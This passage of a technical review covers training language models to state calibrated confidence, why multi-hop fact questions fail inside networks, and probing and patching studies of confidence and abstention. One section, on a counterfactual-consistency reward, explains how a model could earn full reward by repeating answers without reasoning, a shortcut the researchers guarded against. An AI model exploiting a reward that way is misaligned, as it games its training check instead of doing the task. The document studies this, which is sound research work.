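| Reward | ECE, mathematics | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (format training only) | 0.137 | 0.298 | 0.597 | 0.887 |
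| Right answers only | 0.162 | 0.418 | 0.509 | 0.942 |
| RLCR | 0.029 | 0.144 | 0.808 | 0.437 |
| CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.111 | 0.857 | 0.399 |

Plain RLVR again pushed stated confidence close to 100%. On TriviaQA, average confidence rose from at most 82% to about 99%. Both confidence rewards corrected most of this, including on trivia questions unrelated to the training problems. CALIBER's advantage over RLCR on mathematics is small for this model but larger for the 7-billion-parameter model, where CALIBER's ECE was 0.028 and RLCR's was 0.092. The mathematics results look slightly better than they should for every method, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which stage of training to report.

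They also trained versions with the targets swapped, to check whether the pairing of estimates and targets matters. On the three sets of questions outside mathematics, the swapped versions had a higher ECE at both model sizes. On mathematics, the smaller model did about equally well either way.

Even after CALIBER training, both models were far too confident on SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts. They answered only about 5% of its questions correctly, and ECE was 0.296 for the smaller model and 0.399 for the larger one, which implies average confidence of roughly 35% and 45%. Calibration training can also reduce accuracy. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the larger model got 42.8% right after RLCR, compared with 59.9% after plain RLVR and 58.0% after CALIBER.

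### Why low confidence is hard to learn

Rewards of this type have a practical weakness, which Wang, Luo and colleagues traced to the confidence values models write before training starts. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries, and models rarely try low numbers. For a simplified model that picks from a list of confidence values, the researchers show that the push on value $i$ is

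$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

where $\eta_i$ is the model's raw score for that value, $\pi_i$ the probability of writing it, $u_i$ the average reward it would earn and $J$ the average reward overall. Suppose "40%" would earn 0.2 more than average. If the model writes it in half of its responses, the push is 0.1. If it writes it once in a thousand, the push is 0.0002.

Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered ECE, but AUROC did not improve during training because the model moved between a few frequently used confidence values without learning to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. LifeEval found that the confidence of commercial models was similarly insensitive to difficulty.

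Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model by imitation before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each training question 50 times, and the researchers replace the confidence it stated for each answer with the average of its success rate on that question and the answer's score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get $(0.6+1)/2=0.8$ and the wrong ones get $(0.6+0)/2=0.3$, so the average over all 50 still equals the success rate of 0.6. The researchers then select equal numbers of examples for every confidence value, so that the model also practises stating low confidence. It learns to state confidence from all the answers but imitates the reasoning only in the right ones.

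Starting RLCR from a model trained with CalibSFT lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects, with slightly higher accuracy. AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863 on mathematics and from 0.694 to 0.713 on other subjects. The researchers repeated the comparison with four other confidence rewards, and calibration and AUROC improved each time. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning also greatly lowered ECE. Outside mathematics, however, its AUROC was 0.612, below the untrained model's 0.657, so the model had become less confident there without getting better at distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

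In these experiments, ECE on familiar material falls by a factor of five or more while the network stays the same, so architectural limits are unlikely to explain poor calibration on such material. The same conclusion may not hold for unfamiliar material.

### What trained confidence tracks

Yax and colleagues trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy. They added a read-out to each model that estimated, before the model answered a multiple-choice question, how much probability it would give to the right option. Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the read-out's correlation with accuracy was 0.73.

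The researchers compared this confidence with two quantities. Accuracy is the probability the model gives to the right option. Consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are on one option, right or wrong:

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H}{\log M}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal, and $M$ is the number of options. A model that gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each has a consistency of 0.88, but if the 97% option is wrong, its accuracy on that question is 0.01.

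When Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested on arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). When it was trained and tested on medical questions, consistency had the higher correlation (0.94, compared with 0.81 for accuracy). Both tests covered different topics from the training data, but the arithmetic topics were much more alike than the medical ones. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also tracked consistency instead of accuracy when the questions were about science or medicine. Across about 38,000 test questions, confidence shifted from tracking accuracy towards tracking consistency as the questions became less similar to the training data.

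Consistency is a reasonable substitute for correctness when a model knows a subject well, because the answers it gives consistently are then mostly right. It fails when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer. On medical questions where Qwen3.5-9B reliably chose a wrong option, its trained confidence was often high and never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

The models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can detect from its internal state how consistent its answer is, but must learn from examples how often it is right about a given subject. If so, more examples from a new subject should help, but training on one subject won't teach a model to recognize its confident mistakes in another.

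This may also be why RLCR and CALIBER leave so much overconfidence on distant questions. The link is uncertain because those methods train the confidence a model states after reasoning, whereas the read-out gave its estimate before the models answered, and those models answered without written reasoning.

### Training on counterfactual questions

Training experiments on causal reasoning are harder to interpret. Fine-tuning on CLadder questions raises CLadder scores, but a classifier that ignores the causal graph also scores well on the benchmark.

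Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried a reward that needs no answer key in *Better Think Thrice*. Their method, double counterfactual consistency, has a model answer a question, change one premise and answer again, then undo the change and answer a third time. For example, if Ana has 5 apples and buys 3, she has 8. If she had bought 4, she would have 9. When the model restores the original purchase, it should get 8 again. The reward is 1 when the first and third answers match and 0 otherwise.

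The researchers used this check as a filter and as a training reward on six small open models. The filter rejected responses whose first and third answers differed and had the model try again, which took about four attempts on average. The reward was used in reinforcement learning to change the model's weights. Both methods improved accuracy for most models on grade-school mathematics problems with an extra condition or an irrelevant detail, and training did slightly better than filtering. On altered programming questions, the Llama models improved and the others got worse. On the original mathematics problems, the method added little to what a few worked examples achieved.

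A model can earn this reward without causal reasoning, because nothing checks the middle answer. A model that ignored both changes and answered 8, 8 and 8 would get the full reward. Lin and colleagues warn about a similar shortcut, in which the model learns that its last answer should repeat its first, and they stopped training early to prevent it. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for longer, in one example it restated the change instead of reversing it.

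The training also used the test questions, without their answers. That is legitimate for a method meant to adapt a model to the task at hand, but it leaves open whether the improvement would carry over to new problems. The problems involve changing a number or a condition in a calculation whose rules are known, so they don't require a model to notice a confounder or to separate an association from the effect of an action.

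Most of the related work that Lin and colleagues discuss tests models or checks their answers afterwards rather than training them. Hüyük and colleagues (2025), an exception they cite, use counterfactual feedback to elicit reasoning. A more direct experiment would give copies of one model the same amount of practice on hidden causal systems, let only some of the copies intervene, then compare all the copies on systems none of them had seen.

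## What researchers find when they look inside the models

When a model gives two facts correctly but fails to combine them, or gives 95% as its confidence in a wrong answer, researchers can't tell from the text alone whether the network lacked the information it needed or failed to use it. Researchers with access to the weights can look for that information in the network's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. They can record these numbers at any layer or change them partway through a run.

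### Reading activations and replacing them

A probe is a small classifier that estimates something from the activations while the model itself stays fixed. To build one for correctness, researchers record the activations $h$ on many questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{answer is right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

matches the results as closely as possible. If the probe also works on new questions, the activations contain information about whether the model is right. The network may never use that information, though. Activations usually indicate a question's subject, for example. If a model is bad at chemistry, a probe can predict many of its errors by recognising chemistry questions, even if nothing in the network connects chemistry with doubt.

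Patching tests whether an activation affects the answer. Researchers save an activation from one run of the model and use it to replace an activation in a second run. If the answer changes, the inserted activation caused the change, because everything else stayed the same. On Pearl's ladder, a patch is an intervention because it sets $h$, so it can show cause, unlike a probe, which only observes $h$. A patch can still mislead if it puts the network into a state that ordinary text never produces.

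### A two-hop question, layer by layer

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" through six open models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. To answer, a model has to connect the song to John Lennon, and Lennon to Yoko Ono. The researchers left out questions that a model could answer without the song or the word "performer", since those might not require combining facts.

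Researchers read the activations with Patchscopes, a tool that inserts an activation into a separate prompt that describes well-known names such as Syria and Samsung. If the model then describes John Lennon, the activation must encode him. This method shows what an activation encodes, but it doesn't test whether the answer to the original question depends on that activation.

When the models answered correctly, Lennon usually became readable at the word "Imagine" in the early layers. Information then moved to the last word, "is", where Yoko Ono became readable in later layers. The table gives the average layers for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. The failures are questions the model got wrong even though it answered both single-fact questions correctly.

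| Average layer in Llama 3 8B | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Middle entity (Lennon) first readable at "Imagine" | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Key information first moves to the last word | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Answer (Ono) first readable at the last word | 13.5 | 17.2 |

In the failures, information seems to leave "Imagine" before the network has identified Lennon there. However, these averages come from different methods and partly different questions, and the delay doesn't occur in every model. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the middle entity appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes.

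Biran and colleagues attribute the failures to where the network stores its facts. If the network identifies Lennon only in a late layer, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his wife. To test this, they saved an activation from a later layer and inserted it at an earlier layer in a new run of the same question, so that it passed through the early layers again. This method, called back-patching, produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of failures, depending on the model and the word. At the last word, it corrected 47% of failures in Llama 3 8B and 58% in Llama 3 70B.

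The test behind those rates is lenient, because a question counts as rescued if any pair of layers works, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. Some successful patches may only have disturbed the network enough to move an answer from second place to first. A stricter test would be to choose one pair of layers in advance and try it on new questions. Biran and colleagues note that, for this reason, back-patching isn't yet a practical method.

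Researchers using Patchscopes could also read the right answer from the activation at the last word in 33% to 65% of the failures. In those cases, the network may have computed the answer but not output it. But Patchscopes sends the activation through further layers, which might have completed a lookup that the original run did not finish.

### When the answer appears before the middle step

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used the same tool to study how GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) answer questions that need up to four facts. If the network works through the facts in order, the first middle entity should become readable before the answer. In Llama 3, the answer often became readable first, even on questions the model got right.

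| Facts needed | Questions with both entities readable | Answer readable first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37% |
| 3 | 185 | 46% |
| 4 | 116 | 70% |

They call this layer-order inversion and propose that early layers recall many related entities at once, including likely answers, and that later attention layers select among them. A network could then favour an answer before identifying every link that leads to that answer.

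The averages support this less well than the individual questions. In Llama 3, the answer came first on average only for four-fact questions, at layer 4.2 compared with 5.6 for the first middle entity. After the strictest filtering of noisy readings across the whole dataset, that difference shrank to 0.2 layers. In GPT-J, the answer came later on average at every length. Liu and colleagues also warn that readings from early layers can contain common names, such as countries, by chance. An answer that is a common name could therefore seem to appear earlier than it does.

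Their causal test gave mixed results as well. They replaced single activations with corrupted versions and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, early activations at the end of the question mattered more than those at the subject, as expected if early recall of the answer guides the response. In Llama 3, the subject mattered much more.

Back-patching can't settle the disagreement because it should turn some failures into successes under either explanation. For Biran and colleagues, it gives the second lookup access to facts stored in early layers, while for Liu and colleagues, it strengthens the early recall of the answer. Researchers can test between the two by replacing the middle entity with a different one. If the answer depends on a middle step, it should change to match the new entity.

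In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model of late 2024. They built an approximate copy of the network from about 30 million features, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and used it to choose experiments to run on the real model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The answer therefore depended on an intermediate step, identifying the state. The researchers also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin operating alongside that step, so both can apparently contribute to the same answer.

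### Facts stored where the second step can't use them

Zhang and colleagues give a third explanation, based on their eight-layer network. It failed on combinations whose second fact had never been used as a second step in training. The network reliably identified the middle entity by layer 5, so a late first lookup didn't cause the failures.

The cause seems to be that when the network learns a single fact, the lower layers can find the answer by themselves and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output token. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fitting a linear formula that predicts the last layer's activations from those at layer 5. The formula worked almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for two-hop questions, where the upper layers still had to combine the middle entity with the second relation. Training on a single fact therefore doesn't teach the upper layers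 to look it up.

The researchers also used patching to test why the successful cases work. In a two-hop question, they replaced the activation for the middle entity with one for the same entity taken from an unrelated single fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later, the answer stayed correct more often, and accuracy on new combinations rose at the same time. Random noise in the same place lowered accuracy, so the network was using that activation.

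The looped version of this network, which runs the same four layers twice, avoids the problem. After the first pass, its activations for the middle entity closely resembled those for the same entity as an input, with a similarity of 0.81, where 1 is identical. In the standard network, the similarity was about zero. The looped network was also tested on combinations whose second fact had never been used as a second step in training. It got 97% right if the first fact had appeared in training combinations and 84% if it hadn't. With sentences built from real facts, the figures were 79% and 66%.

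| Account | Models | When the middle entity appears | Why the answer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biran and colleagues | Six, 6.9–70 billion parameters | Later in failures, in four of the six | Later layers lack the second fact |
| Liu and colleagues | Two, 6 and 8 billion | Sometimes after the answer | Weak early recall of the answer, or weak selection later |
| Zhang and colleagues | Eight layers, trained from scratch | On time | Upper layers can't look up the second fact |

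In both the first and third accounts, the later layers can't use the second fact, but the accounts differ on whether the first lookup is late. Liu and colleagues disagree with both about the order of the steps. Other causes are also possible. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of this research by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), reports that Yu and colleagues (2025) found that the signal for the middle entity can remain so strong in the upper layers that it outweighs the answer.

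In the failures that matter most in all of these studies, the model answered each fact correctly on its own, so the facts weren't missing. The strongest evidence suggests that the facts are in the network but unavailable at the layer where the second step needs them. That fits the depth theorems, which allow two lookups, and would explain why Claude Opus 4.5 could do four lookups in a row when the prompt listed the facts. This explanation is less certain for the largest models of late 2026, since they may store facts more redundantly.

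### How familiarity can switch off "I don't know"

Lindsey and colleagues also traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a made-up name, the model replied that it couldn't find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features was active, as it seems to be by default whenever a user asks something. When they asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features that respond to familiar people and known answers had suppressed the "can't answer" group.

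When researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, and when they suppressed those features for Jordan, it sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical".

This mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. His name weakly activated the features for familiarity, which reduced the "can't answer" signal. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

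The default probably comes from post-training. When the researchers presented the Batkin question as plain text to continue, instead of as a conversation, the model made up an answer ("Pickleball"). This fits the theorem that a base model will produce false facts, and suggests that post-training partly corrects this.

However, the explanation is incomplete. Activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many interventions needed unusually strong changes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose these cases from the successes.

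Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested the link between confidence and abstention on many more questions. In Gemma 3 27B, they subtracted the average activation on 25 low-confidence questions from the average on 25 high-confidence ones. They then steered the model by adding or subtracting the resulting vector as it processed new questions. The model declined 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

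The model had answered all 50 questions correctly, so the vector doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. But the researchers defined confidence here as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. The vector may therefore partly represent an inclination to abstain, which would make it less surprising that it changes how often the model abstains.

A separate result from GPT-4o avoids this problem. Kumaran and colleagues measured the probability the model gave its chosen answer when it couldn't abstain, then corrected those probabilities using other questions. The corrected probabilities predicted which questions it would later decline much better than question difficulty did, but they left most of the variation unexplained. At about 77% confidence, the model was equally likely to answer or decline. At least some of its uncertainty seems to affect whether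 it answers.

### Internal signals compared with stated confidence

A model's stated confidence often leaves out information the network has about its likely errors. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) gives an extreme example. The average stated confidence of Qwen2-VL, a model with 2 billion parameters, was 87% to 90% on each of 19 sets of clear or degraded images. On one set of dark images, it was 87%, although only 22% of the answers were right. A measure of internal confidence from the same predictions separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.99. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a weaker version of this pattern in models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Probes reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence performed close to chance.

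*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* makes the comparison using forecasts of news events. Its authors work at Goodfire and Eternis, and Eternis developed the first model in the table.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

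For the Eternis model, the probe was better calibrated than stated confidence but no better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones. When the model stated about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and a simple conversion table that replaced 93% with 70% would make much the same correction. For the two GLM models, the probe was also better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones. In some responses, the reasoning had already revealed the answer or a probability, which could have distorted the comparison. Without those responses, the probe's advantage in AUROC was larger for GLM-4.5-Air (0.110, up from 0.092) but smaller for GLM-4.7-Flash (0.055, down from 0.099), where the 95% interval includes zero.

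The comparison also favors the probes because they were trained on forecasts already marked right or wrong (11,835 of them for the GLM probes), while the models' stated confidence was not. Part of the probes' better calibration comes from that training.

How well such a probe works on new questions depends on how much they differ from those it was trained on. The Eternis probe was better calibrated than stated confidence on two other news sources. Its ECE was 0.064 on sports news, compared with 0.089 for stated confidence, and 0.140 on Al Jazeera's reporting, compared with 0.178. In mathematics, a probe for Qwen3-8B trained on one set of problems reached an AUROC of 0.894 on harder competition problems, compared with 0.752 for token probabilities. In a copy of the model trained for calibration, the probe was still better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but stated confidence had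 a lower ECE after a statistical correction (0.125 compared with 0.143).

Neither test covers a new subject, where a probe may miss a model's confident mistakes, as the trained read-outs of Yax and colleagues did.

A probe can also succeed without detecting anything specific to the model. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) asked six models whether they felt they knew an answer before they tried to name it, and their responses were no better than chance. Probes did better, but the best predictor of whether a model would fail was how often the other five models failed on the same question. The probes may largely have measured how hard a question is for models in general. They are still useful for deciding which answers to check, but their success is weak evidence that a model monitors its own knowledge.

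*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that a probe could tell when a model was reasoning from corrupted input, while the model's stated confidence mostly reflected whether the final output looked plausible. The paper adds that being able to read such a state doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of what the model will do.

On familiar subjects, models often contain information about their likely errors, but their stated confidence doesn't fully reflect it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a possible reason from Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that the signals for calibration and for stated confidence lie in unrelated directions in the activations. Training can evidently connect the two to some extent, since rewards based on the Brier score greatly improved stated confidence in models of similar size. For mistakes that a model makes consistently in an unfamiliar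 subject, the information may be absent.

### Whether the network represents causes

A medical example from Lindsey and colleagues comes closest to showing an internal causal model. They described a woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, abdominal pain, a headache and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances, which can be a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication. The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, but features representing it were active inside the model. The pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by the blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, another possible explanation, were also active.

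When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for its other symptoms also became inactive. The model's most likely suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which is common in the bile duct disorders. The model had therefore used the diagnosis to produce its original answer, and its new suggestion also made medical sense.

This is weak evidence that the network represents causes. It comes from one short case study, and the intervention shows what caused the model's answer, not whether the model represents what causes the symptoms. A network that had only learned which symptoms and diagnoses appear together could behave the same way. In another medical example, Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under two diagnoses or had just linked chest pain to heart trouble.

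A stronger test would use a case where association and causation give different answers. Suppose the same patient's blood pressure is normal, but only because she has just taken a drug that lowers it. A normal reading usually counts against preeclampsia, but here it is much weaker evidence, because the drug would have lowered her blood pressure whether or not she had the condition. If the model has a causal representation, the preeclampsia features should stay active when the prompt mentions the drug and weaken when it doesn't. Researchers could then patch the activations for the drug into the prompt that omits it and see whether the diagnosis returns.
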